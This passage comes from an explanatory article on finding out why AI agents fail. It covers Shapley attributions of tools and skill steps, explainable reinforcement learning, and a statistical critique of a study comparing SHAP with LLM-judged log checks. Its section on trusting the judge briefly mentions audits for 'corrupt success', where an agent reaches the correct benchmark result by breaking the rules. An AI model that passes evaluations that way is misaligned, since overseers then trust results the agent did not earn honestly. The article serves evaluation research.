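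Randomness is a bigger problem for agents because it builds up over a run, and the outside world adds more. For example, a customer may phrase a reply differently, or the last seat on a flight may sell out. Averaging over repeated runs still works if the aim is to explain an agent's typical success rate. Eight components have 256 subsets, so testing each subset ten times would take 2,560 runs. However, the average describes many possible runs, and the airline's customer wants an explanation of the one in which the ticket disappeared. If the agent usually reads fares correctly, its average scores may be high even if it misread one in that run.

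### Explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole

SHAP's scores for a single prediction sum to the output, but scores from different steps of a run don't add up this way. A score for the note at step 6 measures a change in the probability of cancelling, while a score for the policy at step 3 measures a change in the probability of a false note, so adding them would be meaningless. Zhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for agents with several kinds of component, where one explanation highlights pixels, another highlights words and a third lists tool calls. Each explanation can be accurate and still leave out how one step led to the next.

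Some chains of models do allow scores to be passed back from the end to the beginning. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes a method for doing this, inspired by the chain rule of calculus, when each model's output is the next model's input. If the note accounts for 0.51 of the probability of cancelling, and one line of the policy accounts for two-thirds of the note, that line would receive about 0.34.

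The method needs numerical outputs and a suitable attribution for every model in the chain. In the airline run, the intermediate results are texts, and a search engine, a customer and a reservation system come between the model's steps. A developer could turn some of the texts into numbers, for example by estimating how likely the note was to be wrong, but can't easily attribute the customer's consent. The simpler solution is to take one number for the entire run as the output and divide it among the agent's tools or instructions. The scores then add up by construction, without combining steps.

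### Scoring an agent's tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies this idea to tools. It is meant to measure how much each tool affected an agent's answer, which logs of tool calls don't show. The method first runs the agent with all its tools and keeps the answer. It then runs the agent with different subsets of tools and measures how similar each new answer is to the original, using a model that converts texts into lists of numbers. These similarities are the values v(S) in the Shapley formula.

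Testing every subset of eight tools would take 256 runs. AgentSHAP reduced this to about 130 by always testing the removal of each single tool and then a random sample of the other subsets. Sampling half of the subsets still takes exponentially more runs as tools are added. With 20 tools, it would take more than 500,000 runs, so the share would have to be far smaller.

Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on simple requests for calculations, share prices and encyclopedia facts:

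- Over three repetitions with three tools, the patterns of scores had an average similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions. The sizes varied more. For one sum, the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.
- Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring one reduced it by 0.05.
- With four irrelevant tools added, such as a music player, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool came first for six of seven requests (86%).

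These results show that AgentSHAP can identify the relevant tool when a request mostly needs one. The removal test is weaker than it looks, because it measures the effect with the same kind of similarity that produced the scores. More importantly, similarity to the original answer doesn't measure correctness. If a faulty price service causes a wrong answer, removing it changes the answer a lot, so the service gets a high score. A developer could replace similarity with a measure of success if someone can judge each answer.

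Horovicz acknowledges that AgentSHAP doesn't capture the order of tool calls, the joint effects of tools, or conversations with several turns. All three matter for the airline agent. Repeating a run 130 times is also risky when the tools can book hotels or cancel tickets, so this kind of test needs a simulated environment.

### Scoring the steps of a written procedure

Developers often give agents a "skill", a document that explains how to do a certain kind of task. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this document into steps and, unlike AgentSHAP, scores them by their effect on the agent's success at test tasks. It deletes different combinations of steps and measures how often the agent succeeds with the rest.

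The experiments covered three procedures, for writing job-offer letters, repairing factory schedules and turning dialogues into diagrams. The procedures had between 9 and 11 steps, which gave 512, 1,024 and 2,048 combinations. With three test cases per combination, exact scores required more than 10,000 agent runs. The paper also proposes a method that needs fewer runs because it tests only some of the combinations, choosing each new one according to where the scores are still most uncertain. Using between 243 and 363 combinations per procedure, it came closer to the exact scores than several other sampling methods limited to the same number of combinations.

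Deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered success faster than deleting those that ranked highest when tested alone or removed one at a time. This comparison used the same combinations that produced the scores, so it doesn't show that the rankings would hold for new tasks. The scores suggested that valuable steps tend to connect a condition to an action. For example, code for considering a different machine when a job would otherwise start too late scored 0.1155. A sentence that explained why Microsoft Word causes a certain formatting problem, but gave the agent no action to take, scored −0.0194.

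Small scores like the second one could be due to chance. If every test result were as uncertain as a coin toss, the scores for the ten-step letter procedure would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 from chance alone. The real noise was probably lower, because the model ran with its randomness setting at zero, but three test cases are too few to conclude that the sentence did harm.

SkillShapley helps a developer edit instructions that an agent will use many times. It can't find the mistake in one failed run, because it scores the steps in the document, not the steps the agent took. SkillShapley also acknowledges the problem with necessary components. In a tightly connected procedure, removing any intermediate step may make the whole task fail, so a badly written step can score highly just because later steps depend on it.

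## What did earlier research on explaining agents work out?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations began with single predictions, but explainable AI also covers how agents act over many steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) traces research on explaining AI decisions back to the mid-1970s, when programs built from hand-written rules could list the rules behind a conclusion. Explaining an agent's behavior over many steps later became its own field, explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024, with methods that explain an agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of its actions, or a single action.

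In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the reward function scores each action's immediate result. The value function, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many of these agents choose the action with the highest Q.

### How sequences differ from single predictions

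Dazeley and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an agent's inputs, unlike a classifier's, depend on its earlier actions. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, listed the same difference and three others:

- The reason for an action may lie far in the past or in a distant goal.
- An explanation may have to mention goals, plans or unexpected events as well as features of the input.
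- Reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of the training data that some explanation methods use.

So when Chaduvula and colleagues in 2026 distinguished explaining static predictors from explaining agents, they were largely applying an older distinction to language models.

The claim is more accurate as a description of where most of the effort went. Dazeley and colleagues found that most research in explainable AI interpreted individual decisions. Even within the newer field, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) described explanations of long-term behaviour as less studied. Gajcin and Dusparic noted that researchers had applied LIME and SHAP directly to an agent's single actions.

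### Which goal favoured the action?

Reward decomposition answers this question by splitting the reward into meaningful types before training. The agent learns a separate value for each type, and the values add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q1(s, a) + Q2(s, a) + …

Take an invented delivery robot that earns 20 points for a delivery, loses 1 point per step and loses 30 points if it slips. A short route takes 4 steps and carries a 10% risk of slipping on ice. A long, dry route takes 10 steps. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the values are:

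| Reward type | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Time | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| Slipping | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | +13 | +10 | +3 |

The robot takes the short route because the time it saves outweighs the expected penalty for slipping. Delivery doesn't affect the choice, so an explanation can leave it out. A designer who thinks the short route is too risky can also see that raising the penalty for slipping above 60 points would make the robot take the long route.

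This explanation is unusually faithful because the robot chooses its route by comparing these totals. But the values are the agent's estimates and can be wrong.

### Why this action and not another?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) cites a 2019 review by Tim Miller, who considered this perhaps the most important lesson explainable AI could take from the social sciences. The alternative often goes unstated. If the airline's customer asks why the ticket is gone, they may mean "Why didn't you move it to the later date?", and the answer is that the fare allows no changes. They may also mean "Why didn't you leave it alone?", and the answer is that the agent misread the fare.

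*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a robot that runs memory exercises. A caregiver asks why the robot ended the task instead of repeating the sequence. The robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

Other methods compare the consequences of the agent's action with those of the user's alternative. One by van der Waa and colleagues, as described by Gajcin and Dusparic, simulates what follows from each action for several steps and reports the outcomes that differ. Another, by Madumal and colleagues, uses a hand-made diagram of causes and effects to compare the chain of effects that follows from each action. *CausalXRL* (2026) removes some of the manual work by inferring causal diagrams from the agent's recorded experience.

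Research on automated planning takes a similar approach, using the planner's explicit model of what each action does. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a tool that lets a user ask, for example, why the plan includes a certain action. The tool changes the model to reflect the question, plans again and shows the user the alternative plan. If the alternative is six steps longer, that explains why the original plan included the action. The user can compare the plans without carrying out either one, but the comparison is only as accurate as the model.

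### What was the action meant to lead to?

Q adds up all future rewards, so it doesn't show when they will arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, break it down by time step:

Q(s, a) = O0(s, a) + γO1(s, a) + γ²O2(s, a) + …

Here Oh is the reward the agent can expect h steps after the action, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. The same method can predict events. If the ice lies on the second step of the robot's short route, the chance of slipping is 0%, 10%, 0% and 0% over the four steps. Comparing this sequence with the one for the long route gives a contrastive explanation that includes when the robot might slip.

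Some actions earn no reward themselves but make later ones possible. In the text adventure *Zork*, a player has to pick up a lamp early on to get through a dark place much later. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, built an agent that produces two kinds of explanation for such games. While it plays, it reports the facts that most influenced each action, such as "egg is interactable". After the game, it searches many recorded runs for steps that depend on one another. Taking the egg always comes before opening it, so the agent gives opening the egg as the reason for taking it.

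People unfamiliar with the game rated these explanations well above those of other systems. But an agent can take two actions in a fixed order out of habit, even if neither depends on the other. Even when a dependency is correct, it shows what an action was useful for in the game, which may not be what caused the agent to choose it.

### Which moments should people see?

Nobody can watch thousands of runs, so some methods summarize a policy by showing a few important moments. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir proposed in 2018, scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

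I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are taken over all available actions. Where the delivery robot chooses between its two routes, the score is 13 − 10 = 3. Suppose that at the top of a staircase one move is worth 15 and another, which sends the robot down the stairs, is worth −100. That state scores 115 and would come first in the summary. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen so that the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical staircases.

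If the robot never comes close to driving down the stairs, though, its choice of route reveals more about its priorities. A high score shows that a mistake would have serious consequences, but not how likely the agent is to make one.

### Do these explanations help people?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each turn. At 14 points they predicted its next target, then saw what it did. One group saw bars for each type of reward the agent expected, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most influenced the agent's estimates. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent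 made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone significantly improved the descriptions. Part of the benefit may come from how the descriptions were graded. They earned credit for saying that the agent maximizes its score, which the reward bars show almost directly.

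Predicting the agent's next move was a harder test. No explanation helped consistently, and predictions didn't improve with practice. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some participants found the amount of information confusing. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

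The reward bars did reveal a fault that was hard to see from the agent's behaviour. The agent predicted penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still reflected those accidents. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars. For a developer, finding such a fault may be more useful than a better average score on a questionnaire.

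*BXRL* (2026) cites a finding that papers in this field rarely evaluate whether people can understand the explanations or which ones they prefer.

### Is SHAP reliable for agents trained by reinforcement learning?

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested whether the inputs that most influence an agent's actions are also the ones it most needs to succeed. They used a simulated moon lander and five simulated robots. To measure influence, they averaged the size of each input's SHAP scores over 1,000 samples for each agent. They then replaced one input at a time with its average value and measured the agent's total reward over 100 episodes. If SHAP's ranking is a good guide to success, replacing a higher-scoring input should leave the agent with less reward, so the correlation between score and reward should be close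 to −1.

| Simulated agent | Number of inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Moon lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The scores were a good guide for the two simplest agents but useless for the hopper. Hiding almost any of the hopper's inputs made it fail, whatever the input's score. Yet when Engelhardt and colleagues trained new hoppers without one of the inputs, most did nearly as well as the original. The original had learned to rely on inputs that a differently trained hopper could do without.

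Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP does worse where a small change in action can cause a sudden, irreversible failure. This can happen to a hopper, which can fall over, but not to a swimmer. The evidence covers only six agents, so their explanation remains a guess, but it is worrying because people most want explanations for irreversible failures, such as the airline agent's cancellation.

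They also warn against reading too much into how scores change during a run. The score for one of the swimmer's inputs switched abruptly from large and positive to large and negative because the action had switched direction, even though the input's importance hadn't changed.

One possible remedy is to explain how well an agent performs instead of its individual actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argued that earlier uses of Shapley values in this field were incorrect or incomplete, and that researchers had overlooked performance as something to explain. Calculating these values takes a lot of computation, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces a faster approximation designed for runs with many steps.

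### What carries over to language-model agents?

The questions "Which goal favoured this action?" and "Why not another action?" make as much sense for the airline's agent as for a robot, and contrastive questions can be asked about any kind of model. The airline could answer the customer's second question by running the task with and without the cancellation in a copy of its booking system, much as van der Waa and colleagues compared simulated outcomes.

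Most of the calculations are harder to transfer to language-model agents. Reward decomposition needs several types of reward, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes the usual reward for these agents as a single score for success or failure at the end. A developer could score rule-following and customer satisfaction separately and estimate the value of each by letting the agent continue many times from the same point. These estimates would show what tends to follow an action, but not necessarily why the model chose it, because a language model can produce its next message without comparing such values.

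*Represented but Not Used* (2026) provides evidence of this gap. In its experiments, language-model agents represented the future value of their options internally but didn't reliably use it. In a grid task, agents kept repeating a poor move although they had already seen that another was better. When the researchers altered the internal signal from which they read the value, the agents' choices changed little, though a related intervention improved them. An explanation based on that signal could therefore describe the value correctly but still be wrong about why the agent made its choice.

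The idea of important moments transfers better. *CARL* (2025) has a language-model agent choose its action in the same state repeatedly, and estimates how critical that state is from how much the final reward varies. In runs of a search agent, most actions made little difference and a few made a large one. This method needs no stored value function, and it avoids the staircase problem because it considers only actions the agent might really take. In the airline run, step 3 would score highly if the agent sometimes wrote a correct note, while step 8 would score zero because the ticket was already gone. *CARL* uses these scores for training, but a developer could use them to decide which steps to inspect.

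Methods that compare a short list of actions have trouble with open-ended text. Numbering the options doesn't solve the problem, because the same number can mean different things in different scenes. Pona and colleagues imagine an agent that picks option 2, which is hiding from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is confronting a lion. A method that tracks the number would predict that the cautious agent confronts the lion, so their method tracks whether the action is cautious or brave. In experiments with a text game and two writing tasks, this gave more consistent counterfactuals than working with individual tokens. However, a person or another model has to choose the right categories.

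The size of the state is another obstacle. Engelhardt and colleagues could replace a robot's joint angle with its average, but a booking record has no average. Peng and colleagues' game agent converts text into a list of simple facts, such as which objects the player is carrying. As a partial solution, an airline agent could keep a similar list of the fare, the customer's consent and the status of the ticket. That would make its record easier to check, provided the agent actually used the list to make decisions.

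Researchers have also begun to use language models to explain other systems. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of a controller's reward function and splits the function into components, which designers used to do by hand. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains one language model to explain the decisions of both reinforcement-learning agents and other language models, though its example of a language model's decision is an answer to a multiple-choice question. *BXRL* proposes explaining patterns of behaviour, such as how often a language model refuses requests, but leaves developing the methods to future work.

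Developers can use older explanation methods almost unchanged if they leave the planning to a conventional planner. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), language models translate a user's question into formal terms, a separate system works out which goals conflict, and a language model puts the answer into ordinary words. The language models could still mistranslate the question or the answer, but the explanation itself comes from the planning model that produced the plan. This approach only works for tasks that someone can describe to a planner in advance, and developers often turn to language-model agents because they can't describe their tasks that way.

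## How do feature scores and log checks compare in a direct test?

The study behind the job classifier, published by Chaduvula and colleagues in February 2026, also compared feature scores with checks on the stored logs of agents' runs. They concluded that methods such as SHAP and LIME give stable explanations of single predictions but can't reliably diagnose failures in runs of many steps. On their project page, they write more strongly that these methods "fail to diagnose" such failures. The experiments support a narrower conclusion.

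### Stable scores for job adverts

The simpler of the two job classifiers scores each word or pair of words by how common it is in the advert and how rare it is elsewhere. The other is a small neural network that scans the advert five words at a time.

To measure the stability of the explanations, Chaduvula and colleagues altered the inputs and checked whether the most influential words stayed in the same order. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

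ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. If two neighbours in a list of five words swap places, ρ is 0.9. If the first and third words swap instead, ρ is 0.6. The simpler classifier scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, a method that always ranked words alphabetically would be very stable but explain nothing. Accurate explanations can also be less stable, because the neural network's response to a word depends on the words around it, so the word's real influence may change when the text does.

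### Recording and judging the agents' runs

For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues used two benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the 50 tasks in TAU-bench Airline, the airline part of the customer-service test *τ-bench*. The other benchmark, *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), contains questions that take a person several minutes of web browsing to answer, such as where to find an early-morning fitness class near a given place. GPT-4.1 attempted 33 of these by controlling a web browser.

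The logs came from HAL, a system for testing many agents in the same way (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). A developer supplies an agent as a function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL then runs the agent on separate computers, records every call to the model and scores the results. The first 21,730 runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the collection now has 29,923 runs with 54 models.

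Chaduvula and colleagues probably analysed runs that HAL had already published. For both agents, Princeton University's leaderboard pages, *TAU-bench Airline* and *AssistantBench*, list the same accuracy as the paper and the same cost to the cent. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether it would have completed a failed task on another try.

A person can't easily read such logs in bulk, since a single log can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. The paper introduces Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that helps people summarize, group and search these logs. For this kind of study, a researcher writes a rubric, a description of a behaviour to look for, and a language model reads each log and decides whether the behaviour occurred. One of HAL's rubrics, for example, flags a web agent that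 keeps repeating the same failed navigation step.

Chaduvula and colleagues wrote six rubrics and used GPT-5 as the judge, giving it the log and the rubric but no access to the agent's internal workings. A flag means the judge found a violation. The table shows the results for the airline runs, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Check | What the agent should do | Flagged in 19 failed runs | Flagged in 31 successful runs |
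|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Act in line with the goal | 12 (63%) | 13 (42%) |
| Plan adherence | Keep to a coherent plan | 4 (21%) | 4 (13%) |
| Tool correctness | Call tools with valid inputs | 6 (32%) | 14 (45%) |
| Tool choice | Pick the right tool for each subtask | 5 (26%) | 9 (29%) |
| State tracking | Keep a consistent record of the situation | 10 (53%) | 6 (19%) |
| Error recovery | Notice errors and recover from them | 13 (68%) | 21 (68%) |

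To compare the checks, they calculated two ratios that Kapoor and colleagues had already used for HAL:

prevalence ratio = P(flag | failure) / P(flag | success)

relative success = P(success | flag) / P(success | no flag)

State tracking gave the clearest result. Its flag appeared in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful runs, a prevalence ratio of about 2.7. Of the 16 flagged runs, 6 succeeded, compared with 25 of the 34 unflagged runs, a relative success of 0.51. This check is meant to catch errors like the false note in the invented airline run.

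### How strong is the airline result?

Chaduvula and colleagues write that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". That figure is relative. The success rate was 73.5% in runs without the flag and 37.5% in runs with it, a difference of 36 percentage points. The word "reduces" suggests causation, which these data can't establish, because a difficult task may lead an agent both to lose track of the situation and to fail for some other reason.

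The finding rests on 16 flagged runs, of which 10 failed and 6 succeeded. Chance could produce a gap like this in so few runs, and although the paper gives no significance test, its percentages are enough to calculate one. Suppose 16 flags fell at random on 50 runs, 19 of which had failed. The probability that exactly k flags would fall on failed runs is

P(k) = C(19, k) × C(31, 16 − k) / C(50, 16)

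where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. On average, about 6 flags would fall on failed runs. The probability of 10 or more is 0.017. Fisher's exact test also counts results at least as unlikely in the other direction, here 2 or fewer, which have a probability of 0.010. The total gives p ≈ 0.027.

The state tracking gap would usually count as statistically significant if the researchers had run only that check. But they ran six and singled out the one with the largest gap. The simplest correction multiplies p by six, which gives about 0.16. This correction is strict, especially if the checks overlap, so the finding may well be real, but it needs confirmation on more runs. None of the other five checks comes close to significance. Their smallest p-value is 0.24, for intent alignment.

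The success counts don't match either. The paper's results table lists 28 successes and 22 failures, in agreement with HAL's published accuracy of 56%. Yet the percentages for all six checks fit only 31 successes and 19 failures. If the only difference is that the percentages count three failed runs as successes, the effect depends on which three they were:

| Flagged runs among the three | Flagged in 22 failed runs | Flagged in 28 successful runs | p |
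|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (45%) | 6 (21%) | 0.13 |
| All three | 13 (59%) | 3 (11%) | 0.0005 |

So the discrepancy could make the evidence much weaker or much stronger. Someone could resolve it fairly easily, because *TAU-bench Airline* has logs from 26 evaluations of 50 tasks each, or about 1,300 runs.

A larger sample would also help with unexpected results. In the airline runs, for example, the judge flagged tool-correctness errors more often when the agent succeeded, but the difference is small enough to be chance (p ≈ 0.39) and may not need an explanation. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag picks up minor errors and that agents with the flag may be attempting more complex tool use. This is plausible, since Kapoor and colleagues found tool errors in 98% of failed runs and in every successful run on a scientific coding benchmark.

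### Two successes on AssistantBench

The results for the web agent are much weaker, since it succeeded on only two of 33 tasks. Two successes would normally mean an accuracy of 6%, yet the paper reports 17.39%. Partial credit almost certainly explains the difference. Yoran and colleagues give a text answer credit for the words it shares with the correct one. A numerical answer scores

max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller))

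where "larger" and "smaller" refer to the agent's answer and the correct one. An answer twice as large as the correct number scores 0.70, and one ten times as large scores 0. An average of 17.39% over 33 tasks is a total of 5.74 points. The two successes can supply at most 2 of them, so the 31 runs that count as failures earned at least 3.74.

Whether a run counts as a success therefore depends on a cutoff. In their own log analysis, Kapoor and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.75 for most checks, but counted any score above zero as a success when they looked at tool failures and crashes. Considerably more of the web agent's runs would count as successes under the looser rule.

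Chaduvula and colleagues describe poor tool choice as a decisive error on AssistantBench because the judge flagged it in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. But two runs picked at random from the 33 would both lack that flag 29% of the time. They also call plan violations a "hard blocker", an error that rules out success, but the judge flagged only one run for this.

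They then contrast "slow" failures on the airline tasks, where small inconsistencies build up, with "fast" failures on the web, where one wrong choice ruins the run. The pattern may be real, but the model, tools and tasks all differed between the two benchmarks, so the comparison can't show which of them was responsible.

### Can we trust the judge?

The judge flagged poor error recovery in two-thirds of the successful airline runs and poor intent alignment in both successful web runs. Either the judge flagged problems too readily, or many successful runs contained real mistakes.

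*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, because the correct outcome is often an unchanged database. An agent could misread a booking, do nothing as a result and still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes auditing *τ-bench* runs for "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right result by breaking the rules. The audit checks what the agent did separately from what it said about the airline's policy.

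But the judge may have been wrong. Transluce warns that language models interpret rubrics literally and that a concept such as "cheating" can be easy to recognize but hard to define. It now recommends using Docent differently, with people reviewing and editing a plan for the analysis. Knowing the outcome could also bias a judge. If the end of a log shows that a customer lost a ticket, the judge may be more likely to find an inconsistency earlier in the run.

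Kapoor and colleagues compared some of HAL's flags with human judgments. People agreed with 94% of 36 flags for wrong inputs on airline tasks, and with 87% of 49 flags for violated instructions on AssistantBench. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how many violations the judge missed. The airline rubric was also narrow, as it covered only whether the last tool call used the right tool with a wrong input. A criterion like "Keep a consistent record of the situation" leaves much more to interpretation. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their judge introduces subjectivity and leave human checks to future work.

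### Applying SHAP to the flags

Chaduvula and colleagues combined the two approaches in what they call a bridging experiment. They turned each airline run into six yes-or-no values, one for each check. They then trained a simple model to predict success from these values and used SHAP to explain its predictions.

The model is linear, so the SHAP score of a flag in one run is w(x − q), where w is the flag's weight in the model, x is 1 if the run has the flag and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the share of runs with the flag. Each published score is the average absolute value of this number over all runs, which equals |w| × 2q(1 − q). Dividing by 2q(1 − q) gives the approximate size of each weight, assuming SHAP used the same 50 runs throughout.

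| Check | Runs flagged | Average SHAP score | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 25 | 0.473 | 0.95 |
| State tracking | 16 | 0.422 | 0.97 |
| Tool correctness | 20 | 0.415 | 0.86 |
| Tool choice | 14 | 0.122 | 0.30 |
| Error recovery | 34 | 0.115 | 0.26 |
| Plan adherence | 8 | 0.090 | 0.33 |

Intent alignment ranks first by SHAP score only because its flag was more common, and its weight is almost the same as state tracking's. A developer who wants to know which violations matter across all runs may prefer the SHAP scores, but the weights better show how much a violation matters when it occurs. Either way, 50 runs is a small sample for estimating six weights.

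The top three checks also show the largest differences between failed and successful runs. Both calculations use the same flags, so their agreement doesn't confirm the earlier result.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that SHAP is useful for finding overall patterns but can't show where or how a particular run went wrong. In this experiment, no method could have found a faulty step from the six values SHAP received, because they contain no step numbers, tool calls or messages. The paper's comparison describes Docent as aware of time, tools and state, and SHAP and LIME as aware of none of these. But SHAP received only the verdicts that Docent's judge had reached from the full log.

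The SHAP scores also describe the wrong model for this purpose, because they explain how a small model predicts success rather than how o4-mini chose its actions. A direct test would have measured how much each part of o4-mini's context influenced one of its decisions, as the Shapley values did for the cancellation in the invented airline run.

The study also did not measure how well the judge finds faulty steps. Chaduvula and colleagues write that their method "consistently localizes behaviour breakdowns", but their results are counts of how many runs received each flag. To test the claim, they would have needed to compare the judge's answers with faulty steps that people had already marked. Because the study has no measure that applies to both methods, it cannot show which one explains better. It reports stability for the explanations of job adverts and associations with failure for the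 agents' logs.

The study does show that the methods provide different information. Feature scores measure what influenced a model's output, while log checks are used to look for a particular kind of mistake in a run. Log checks are useful even when they don't identify causes. For example, Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 running an agent supplied with *τ-bench* when they used Docent to discover that the agent's instructions included examples from the test itself, which made its scores meaningless.

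But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their flags don't establish why a run failed, since correcting one error might have exposed another. They didn't have the computing budget to replay the runs with each error corrected.

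## Can the step that caused a failure be found?

Checking a log can show that an agent made a certain kind of mistake, but to fix the agent, a developer also needs to know where the run went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides the diagnosis of a failed run into three questions: whether the agent failed, why it failed, and when the failure became inevitable. Failure attribution means identifying the step or component responsible. Researchers either read the log and judge which step caused the failure, or change a step and rerun the agent from there.

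### Naming the kind of failure

Cemri and colleagues developed MAST, a classification of failures in systems where several agents work together. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its 14 failure modes, which fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as no condition for stopping; poor coordination, such as agents ignoring each other's messages; and inadequate checking of results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the MAST collection contains 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, labeled by a language model.

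Such categories can show developers which problems are common, but not what made a particular run fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST's creators report that failures of checking are common in successful runs too.

### Reading the log for the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the most widely used definition of the step to blame. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were and let the later ones adjust. Call the new run τ(t). The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the new one succeeds. A run can have several decisive mistakes, so the decisive step is the earliest:

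t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

In the airline run, t* is 3, because the agent would not have cancelled the ticket if the note at that step had been correct. Stopping the cancellation at step 6 would also have saved the ticket, but step 3 comes first.

The definition is not fully exact, because under it the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Suppose the airline agent had begun by mistyping the booking number, received an error message and tried again. If everything after the typo then went perfectly, the run would succeed, so the harmless typo would count as the decisive step. A sensible annotator would ignore it, but that takes judgment, because the definition doesn't exclude it.

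Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failed runs, a collection they named Who&When. In 126 of them, which had at most 10 steps each, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and had up to 130 steps each. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They sometimes had to visit a website themselves to check whether an agent had missed information on it.

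The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, it received the whole log at once. In the second, it received one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, it received the whole log and was asked to choose the half that contained the mistake, then the half of that half, and so on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o was also given the solution to the original question.

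| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o named the responsible agent most accurately when it was given the whole log, but in short runs it then did worse than a random guess at naming the step. When it went through the log step by step, it was more accurate about the step and less accurate about the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent requires a view of the whole run, while details are easy to miss in a long text.

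A developer may not need the exact step. When any answer within five steps of the label counted as correct, reading the whole log gave a correct answer on 43.1% of the long runs. This is a lenient test, because the window covers 11 steps and these runs average only about 29. The methods were more useful for finding overall patterns. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents was most often to blame.

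### How good are newer models?

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra named the correct step in 52.4% of the short runs (33 of 63), and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones (11 of 28). Both are large improvements on GPT-4o, and newer models may do better still. However, because there were only 28 long runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 39.3% figure is wide, from about 24% to 58%.

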